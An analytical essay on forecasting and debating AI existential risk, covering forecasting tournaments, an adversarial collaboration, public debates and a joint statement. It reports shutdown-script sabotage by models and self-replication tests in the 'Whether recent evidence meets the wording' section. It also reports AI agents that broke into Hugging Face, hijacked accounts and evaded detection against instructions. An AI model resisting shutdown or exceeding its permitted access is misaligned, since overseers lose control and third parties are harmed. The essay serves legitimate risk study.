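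In the superforecasters' defence, multiplying their 0.38% by four still leaves most of the gap. The result is about 1.5%, half of what the experts gave without assuming anything about dates. The superforecasters mostly doubted that capable AI would kill everyone, and benchmark scores don't test that. The climate results also suggest that the experts may have expected faster technological change in general. That would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate elsewhere, without showing any special insight into AI's dangers.

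The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This result supports neither the superforecasters' views nor the claim that accurate people worry more. There was little chance of finding a connection, because the participants most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed in their short-term forecasts, so the outcomes could reveal little about which group had better judgment.

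Anyone who adopted 0.38% only because it was the superforecasters' estimate therefore has a reason to raise it somewhat. The same evidence is not a reason to adopt the experts' 3%, let alone 50%.

### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in the summer of 2025, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years, whereas a tournament records opinion once. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them. Most of the rest presumably reflects how unsure each expert was.

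The panel's experts have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth survey, in which the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on one coding benchmark for 2026, when a system had already reached 33%. In April 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

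The superforecasters, who expected slower progress than the experts in the 2022 tournament, seem to have learned from their earlier misses. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at that level of reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do. Their median date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Both dates assume that such AI arrives this century.

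Members have also revised their view of how much AI will matter. In mid-2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked them to place AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer. Because the same people replied, these are real changes of mind, but they are small, and the scale measures the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad.

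Forecasters who expect fast AI progress are harder to grade. AI 2027 gives a single dated scenario without attaching a probability to each event. A grader can check whether events are happening earlier or later than the scenario says, but can't calculate a Brier score. A fair comparison with the superforecasters would require its authors to put probabilities on the same questions.

It is unclear whether anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe has changed. The panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

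| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute gives no overall figure, but a consistent person's overall estimate should lie between the two columns. For 2100 that means at most about 10%, slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The panel has different members, and the tournament drew heavily on effective altruism, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The median in the AI Impacts surveys rose, but different people may have answered each survey. The panel's survey also closed a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the institute asks the same members the same question again, it will have much better evidence of whether views have changed than any of these comparisons provide.

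Splitting the question this way also shows how much of a dispute over catastrophe comes from disagreement about the speed of AI progress. If two people accept the medians in the bottom row, but one is certain of rapid progress and the other of slow progress, their estimates differ by a factor of five. In 2022, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates for the same outcome differed by a factor of almost six. Unless the two groups disagreed completely about speed, they must also have disagreed about how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

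The wording of the panel's questions has also caused problems. One question asked members what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. The institute then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) objected that these are different things. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both that post and its report.

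### What scores cannot settle

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but nobody has one for the arrival of machines more capable than people. A sceptic can compare AI to the many technologies that didn't end civilization, while a concerned person can compare it to the arrival of humans, which was bad for many other species. Forecasters can't use scoring rules to decide which comparison is better.

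Forecasting tournaments also cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' 3% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast a score of about 0.00001. Both scores are excellent. Testing whether someone's 0.38% forecasts are too low would take hundreds of comparable questions, because even if the forecasts were exactly right, only about one in 263 of the events would happen.

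Superforecasters' skill is also short-range. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as well as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away, but 2100 is more than 70 years away. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are much tidier than most real problems. People who are good at estimating whether a treaty will pass by March may have no advantage in judging whether an AI system could hide its goals.

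AI forecasters now raise the same difficulty. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus and found no significant difference. AI systems could cheaply answer thousands of questions, including conditional ones, such as how a pause would change the chance of a serious accident. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. On extinction itself, AI systems may only repeat what people have written, as Kauk suspected of the language models he questioned.

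The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Either way, people could still disagree about whether such a system would be dangerous.

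## Adversarial collaboration and the search for decisive questions

Forecasters can learn the answer to a question without getting closer to agreement, as may happen in 2030 with the question about Nick Bostrom. A question can help settle a dispute only if it is a crux, meaning its answer would change someone's view of the main issue. One way to look for such questions is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together, try to describe each other's views fairly, and say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

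The method is easiest to use when researchers can collect the evidence immediately. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), psychologists tested three hypotheses about political ideology and reluctance to revise beliefs, including that people on the right are more rigid. They registered their plans beforehand and ran two studies with 6,181 Americans in total. Nobody can run such a study on a catastrophe that might happen by 2100, so people who disagree about AI have to look for earlier events that would provide evidence about the risk.

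Even scholars who can test their theories seldom abandon them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of this last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which is useful even if neither side is shown to be right overall.

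### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full results in 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to give estimates above 10%.

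The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count.

The project lasted eight weeks. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls, in which the two people summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

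| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments may have had little to do with it. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, so that person may have been just as worried as before. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and the last gave no reason.

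### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that superforecasters hadn't absorbed the case for worrying about AI, or that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar answers. Both said the best sceptical arguments were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could also explain why alignment is difficult and why competition might make companies careless. However, they often credited the other side with the argument that an extreme danger deserves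 caution even if it is unlikely. The concerned participants used this argument much less, probably because they didn't think the danger was unlikely.

This is good evidence that simple ignorance does not explain the disagreement. However, the researchers themselves judged how similar the summaries were. A stricter test would have mixed sceptics' own arguments with concerned participants' imitations and asked other sceptics to tell them apart. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. But if misunderstanding were the main cause of the disagreement, dozens of hours of discussion should have narrowed it by much more than a few points.

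### How much an answer is worth

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, in which case they might agree once they knew what had happened. Suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth is very unlikely, and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. In 2030 they would know whether it had happened, and they would agree almost completely about the risk.

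To find out whether any real question came close to this, the researchers collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it happened. From these answers the researchers calculated what the chance of catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen.

They then measured each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the main question from its answer. Call the crux C and the existential catastrophe U. If P means probability, then:

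value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures the size of the change from an old probability p to a new one q:

D(q, p) = q log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

This is the expected improvement in log score from using the new probability instead of the old one, if the new one is right. The researchers used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%.

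In their worked example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks a certain event would be reassuring and gives it a 20% chance of happening.

| Does the event happen? | Chance | New estimate of catastrophe | Chance × new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 1.24% |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 23.76% |
| Total | 100% | | 25.0% |

The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the participant's current estimate of 25%, because nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move their view in one direction on average. If the participant expected to end up at 20% on average, they would already have reason to think 25% too high and should lower it now. They can still think a small rise more likely than a fall, as here, if the fall would be correspondingly larger.

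With logarithms to base 10, D is about 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Weighting these by the chance of each outcome gives a value of information of about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.244, so this question is worth about 5% as much. The best question in the study reached at least that percentage for half of the concerned participants and at least 9.5% for half of the sceptics, though the sceptics had far less uncertainty to remove.

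The same rule limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. If sceptics say that almost nothing likely to happen by 2030 would alarm them, this follows from their low starting estimate and doesn't show stubbornness.

### What the groups expected to learn by 2030

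The table shows the groups' median answers for some of the events, all of which had to happen by 2030. The estimates of catastrophe are conditional on the event happening.

| Event | Concerned: chance | Concerned: estimate of catastrophe | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War lasting at least a year between major powers | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that experts accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
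| Two disasters caused by AI, the second larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |
| AI that reliably writes long programs without bugs | 65% | 25% | 70% | 0.12% |
| A US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% |

A solution to alignment would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. The sceptics never thought an unsolved theoretical problem was a strong reason to expect extinction. A pair of AI disasters, or an AI that swung an election on its own initiative, would have alarmed them more. The concerned group found questions about alignment the most informative, so each side could spend years investigating its own main uncertainty without giving the other much reason to change its estimate.

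Faster American economic growth, a partisan split over AI, and a legal requirement to test AI systems are familiar topics, but none had any value as a crux for the median person in either group. The wording of the questions may explain this in some cases. For example, both groups cared whether AI systems would seek power, but they gave little weight to the prospect of four published demonstrations of it, partly because they thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

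The answers on programming help explain why years of rapid AI progress have done little to unite the two sides. Both groups already expected AI to become a very good programmer, and the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% whether or not it did. Such sceptics can be impressed by every new model and still see no reason to fear extinction.

### The best shared crux

In a dispute, a question's effect on the gap between two people's estimates matters more than its effect on either estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues call this effect the question's value of discrimination. It equals the two people's current disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer, so it is positive if the answer should bring them closer and negative if it should drive them apart. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on the same logarithmic scale, by calculating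 how much each person's expected score would improve if they switched to the other's estimate and the other was right.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and evade shutdown. One of two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, was the best crux for only seven.

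The report works through the calculation for two participants, whom it calls Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, gave the finding a 15% chance, and Yael, who was concerned, gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator reports these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
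| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate the expected gap, the researchers need a single probability for the finding, so they take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives 22%. The expected disagreement is 5.35% smaller on the logarithmic scale. The report converts this into 1.22 percentage points, but averaging the ordinary gaps in the table gives a reduction of about one point. Either way, more than 90% of the disagreement would remain.

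Blake and Yael would move closer only if no evaluator reported these abilities. If one did, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake, and their median estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but they saw only a 1% chance of such a report. The two sides therefore mostly expected to converge as uneventful years gradually reassured the concerned.

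Concerned participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. One added ten percentage points because it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while another thought it would be slightly reassuring that evaluators could discover the problem by 2030. Someone who reports that "both sides agree that replication is the key test" should therefore ask what each person would conclude from the result.

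### Whether recent evidence meets the wording

The question requires an evaluator to establish all three abilities in the real world or in a test that closely simulates it. METR's time-horizon measurements don't meet this standard, however high the figure. Experiments from 2025 came closer. In *RepliBench*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested separate parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, and found that models could do many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so that they could finish a task. Neither result establishes all three abilities, though both concern models that are now well behind the best.

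The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came closest to showing that they could acquire resources, since they got onto the internet and hijacked accounts. They also operated undetected for weeks, but that doesn't show they could survive a determined attempt to switch them off. The incident doesn't meet the wording unless an evaluator also concludes that the agents could copy themselves and evade shutdown.

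It may come closer to another of the study's questions, whether developers will disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI had told the agents to attempt attacks but not to attack Hugging Face, so people could dispute whether the agents acted on their own initiative and whether stopping them counts as disabling the system. If the answer is yes, then according to the 2023 medians, the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe should be 30% and the sceptics' 0.20%. The gap between the groups would have widened by several percentage points, even though both regarded such an event as a bad sign.

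The replication question is also vague about how hard an AI must be to shut down. A program that rents computers from several companies and starts a new copy whenever one stops might count. A system that can survive a coordinated government effort to remove it might also count, though it would be far more alarming. One sceptic pointed out that an AI might have the three abilities "but only barely", and might not want to harm anyone. If the evaluator publishes a borderline finding, the two sides will probably disagree about whether it counts.

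The report identifies participants only by aliases, so outsiders can't tell from public statements whether any of them has changed their views since 2023. But by the end of 2030, we will know which group better forecast the answer to the replication question. Based on the groups' median forecasts, a positive finding would favour the concerned by 25 to 1, while the absence of one would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1.

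### A thousand years of AI

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things in the more distant future, but they agreed more than their headline risk estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Most sceptics therefore did not base their low risk estimates on doubt that AI would become powerful.

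At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned: chance of a bad outcome | Sceptics: chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
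| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

Each row gives a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the whole period. The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three sceptics said this would never happen, and some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

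The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay after AI surpasses people at most mental work. Some important tasks may still need people, much as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. Physical skills may take longer to develop than mental ones, and an AI would need them to gain power over physical resources. Society might decide not to use the technology widely. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

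The similar totals for the next thousand years are fairly weak evidence of agreement, because nobody has shown any ability to forecast the year 2600. People with similar totals may also favour different policies, since someone who expects trouble in 2600 has time to prepare, while someone who expects it in the 2040s may want an immediate pause. The figures for this century are more useful. The final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170, but those for the wider set of bad outcomes differed by a factor of less than five. A sceptic who gives a 7.6% chance to one of these outcomes within a lifetime still takes the risk seriously.

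The groups also disagreed much more about extinction from loss of control than from misuse. The concerned group's median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. For people causing extinction by misusing AI, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has since written in a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that superforecasters and experts had been "relatively aligned" in the institute's work on biological and cyber risks from AI. Separate talks about misuse might therefore make progress even if talks about extinction as a whole do not.

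Explosive economic growth was a less promising subject because participants disagreed about what it would imply for the risk. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 43%, and the sceptics' was 2%. But of all 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it would make no difference. Some expected it to mean that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

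### Whose change of mind would matter

The last explanation was that broader differences between the groups affected how they thought about AI. The clearest evidence came from questions about other people's views. Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe had halved.

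This may be more than loyalty, because trusted peers may have seen new evidence. But people mostly trusted only their own group. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would make no difference if those researchers changed their minds. One explained that if the researchers' reasoning didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds. This made the question the most divisive in the study. If the researchers stay worried, which both groups thought more likely, the concerned group will become slightly more worried and the sceptics won't change their views.

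The five researchers include Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who were both still worried in 2026. Unless Christiano or Soares becomes much more optimistic by 2030, the other three would all have to halve their estimates.

The groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Concerned participants would rely on a multi-step theoretical argument, such as the one for instrumental convergence. Sceptics wanted to see the predicted behaviour first, because many well-argued predictions about technology have been wrong. This difference over standards of evidence fits the view that the dispute is deep in places. But the sceptics did name demonstrations that would worry them, so the two sides had some common ground.

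Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't say why people trusted different arguments. They noticed that the sceptics were more punctual and spent longer on each question, and early readers of the report guessed that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences. These are only impressions of 22 people, and the study can't show how much personality matters, if it matters at all.

### Better questions from conditional trees

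The collaboration left a gap because participants considered each crux separately, though several surprising events might happen together. If evaluators find self-replicating AI, for example, AI is also more likely to be writing better AI, so nobody can add up the effects of the two events as if they were independent.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. A conditional tree starts with one event and branches on whether it happens. An interviewee might first name the event by 2030 that would most change their view of extinction risk, then say what they would want to know next if it happened and if it didn't. The interviews produced 75 questions.

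Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the institute used to calculate the value of information. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the average one from the interviews was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This is a better way to choose questions, because popular ones tend to concern the next model or benchmark, which many people find interesting but don't think bear on extinction. But the study did not test whether better questions bring opponents closer together. The ratings also came only from superforecasters, and in the 2023 collaboration the questions that mattered most to them mattered much less to the concerned participants.

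### How far to trust the results

With 11 people in each group, one unusual participant can change which question ranks first, and many of the rankings were not reliable once the researchers allowed for chance. Both groups were also highly selected. Nobody joined to represent people who put the risk at, say, 5%. The sceptics had already been through the months-long 2022 tournament, so people easily persuaded by argument may have left the pool before this project began. The project may therefore be better evidence about firmly held views than about how informed people generally respond to argument.

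Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants for work on AI risk, paid for the study. Its staff recommended or approved the experts on the concerned side and helped choose background reading for the sceptics. The sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, while the concerned group had no similar course in sceptical thought. The official answer to the main question would also depend on a panel of the foundation's own researchers, more than 80% of whom would have to agree that AI had caused the catastrophe.

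This gave the funder influence over how the concerned side's case was presented, but it is unlikely to have produced the main result. Any advantage would have gone to the side that hoped to alarm the sceptics, and the sceptics barely changed their minds. The unequal hours are a stronger reason to doubt the result. The concerned participants spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics, partly because they had less to read, and they might have changed their minds more if they had studied the sceptics' case as thoroughly.

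A more basic objection is that the calculations need an exact probability for every event. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not chance, and that a single number can hide this. Its example is a die known to have a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. Similarly, a participant who said 0.1% might have accepted anything from 0.01% to 2%, and the gap between the groups would then be less certain than the medians suggest. However, a wide enough range is never wrong and gives a government little help in choosing a policy. The study could have asked for both a best guess and a range.

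Participants' statements about what would change their minds were also unstable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their starting point, though one participant said 90% and another 6%. Many said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but during the project some lowered them because governments were paying more attention to AI.

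The institute could test how reliable such statements are without waiting for 2030. It could ask the same 22 people what their estimates are now and which of the study's events they think have already happened, then compare their actual changes of mind with the ones they predicted in 2023.

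## Structured dialogue and joint scientific assessment

The eight-week collaboration was probably the most careful attempt so far to get concerned people and sceptics to persuade each other, and it barely moved either group's estimates. Most other ways of bringing opponents together have more modest aims. People tend to call all of them "dialogue" even though their organizers hope to change different things, which makes it hard to judge whether any one of them has worked.

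| Format | Who does the work | What organizers hope to change |
|---|---|---|
| Public debate | Teams of advocates in front of an audience | What onlookers think of the issue |
| Facilitated dialogue | Opponents and a neutral host, often in private | What opponents believe about each other |
| Joint statement | Opponents who write one text | What outsiders believe about how far the two sides disagree |
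| Citizens' panel | Members of the public chosen by lot, after briefings from several sides | What governments know about informed public opinion |
| Joint fact-finding | Experts whom several parties accept | Which facts everyone argues from |

A private workshop can succeed even if no participant changes their risk estimate, and a debater can persuade a whole audience without learning anything about the other side.

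### The Munk Debate

In the Munk Debates, a public debate series, the audience votes on a motion before and after the debate, and the side that increases its share of the vote wins. The motion on 22 June 2023 was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

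Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points towards the sceptics. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, although about 64% of the audience would still have supported the motion. The swing was small for the series, in which swings have ranged from nothing to 28 points. It is also a net figure, so more than 3% of the audience may have changed their minds, although Munk Debates (2023) also described the result as 3 percent changing their opinions. The swing would have been the same if 20% had moved to the sceptics and 17% had moved the other way.

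A three-point shift is too small to show which side argued better. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and some people may not have replied. If nobody changed their mind, but half of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents replied, support would appear to fall from 67% to 64%. Even a complete count would have been hard to interpret, because the larger side has more people who could switch. If the two teams had been equally persuasive and about 9% of the people on each side had switched, the majority would also have lost three points.

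The motion was vague as well. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree that AI "poses an existential threat". People who voted against it could also have meant different things. LeCun argued that engineers will keep superintelligence under control, while Mitchell argued that nobody will build it for a long time. The vote apparently offered no way to abstain. At an earlier American debate on whether to trust the promises of AI, 29% of the audience started out undecided, according to Vice's *how to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence*.

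### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a more informative study of an audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, before the audience asked questions. Of the about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, so the study could track individuals, which is impossible with the published Munk totals.

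The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

Newcomers changed their views the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their confidence rose more than any other group's. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the event, how much people knew about the subject was not significantly linked to how worried they were, but afterwards those who knew less were more worried.

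Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study, but the published figures show no sign of tampering, and the paper acknowledges most of its weaknesses. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. The study had no comparison group. The second survey took place the same evening, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Newcomers moved towards the view of the only committed advocate on the stage, and they might well have moved the other way if LeCun had given the talk. The finding about experts fits the forecasting projects, in which people who already knew the arguments hardly changed their minds, but a sample of ten people adds little to that evidence.

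The audience's answers to another question show that agreement with a short statement may be a poor guide to how large people think the danger is. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the wording of the 2023 statement that many AI scientists signed. Before the talk, 93% agreed, though 43% of the audience put the risk below 40%. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters also agreed with the statement.

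The organizers of a citizens' panel try to avoid the problems of an event like the one at Harvard. They choose members by lot, so that nobody attends because the event's title appealed to them, invite witnesses from several sides, and allow days for discussion. They want to learn what the public would think given time to consider the matter. Such a panel could reveal a good deal about people's values, such as how long a delay in new medicines they would accept for a given reduction in risk. It would help little in estimating the risk itself, because its members would have to rely on the same experts who disagree.

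The Harvard results suggest that an hour with one speaker can raise newcomers' estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, so a panel's conclusions may also depend heavily on who briefs it. Organizers could check this by running two panels that hear the same positions from different witnesses. If both reached similar conclusions, governments would have more reason to take them seriously.

### A failed search for disagreement

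In July 2025 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, hosted a two-day workshop. The participants included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*; Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*; and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for questions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a text from his conversations with both sides, and the group rewrote it until everyone thought it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It lists 11 points of agreement, some of which the table shows beside the remaining disagreements.

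| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will soon follow |
| Benchmarks | AI may outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much such scores say about real work |
| Reliability | At the end of 2029 AI may still fail at tasks as simple as booking a flight | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or need much longer |
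| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against AI far more capable than people |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automated research would lead to superintelligence |

The two sides also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should be open about their safety measures, and that governments need more technical expertise.

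None of the participants reports changing their mind about the long-term future, but they learned that they had misjudged how much they disagreed about the next few years. Readers can learn the same thing from the essay, though nobody has measured whether they do. The participants were also unusually willing to cooperate. The parties to the Swedish mining dispute that Johansson studied had far more reason to be hostile, yet neutral talks could help them accept one another's views as reasonable.

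### What "before strong AGI" does

Much of the agreement depends on one condition. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the essay defines "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as the best people. They could do nearly everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept two statements about it:

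1. Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. When AI takes over one task, people will mostly move to another, and industries will adopt it gradually.
2. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.

People can accept both statements and still expect very different futures, because neither statement gives the probability that strong AGI will arrive. Suppose two people agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 15% if strong AGI arrives by 2035 and 1% if it doesn't. If one of them thinks strong AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then, their overall estimate is 0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 1%, or 9.4%. If the other thinks the chance is 2%, their overall estimate is about 1.3%, roughly one-seventh as high.

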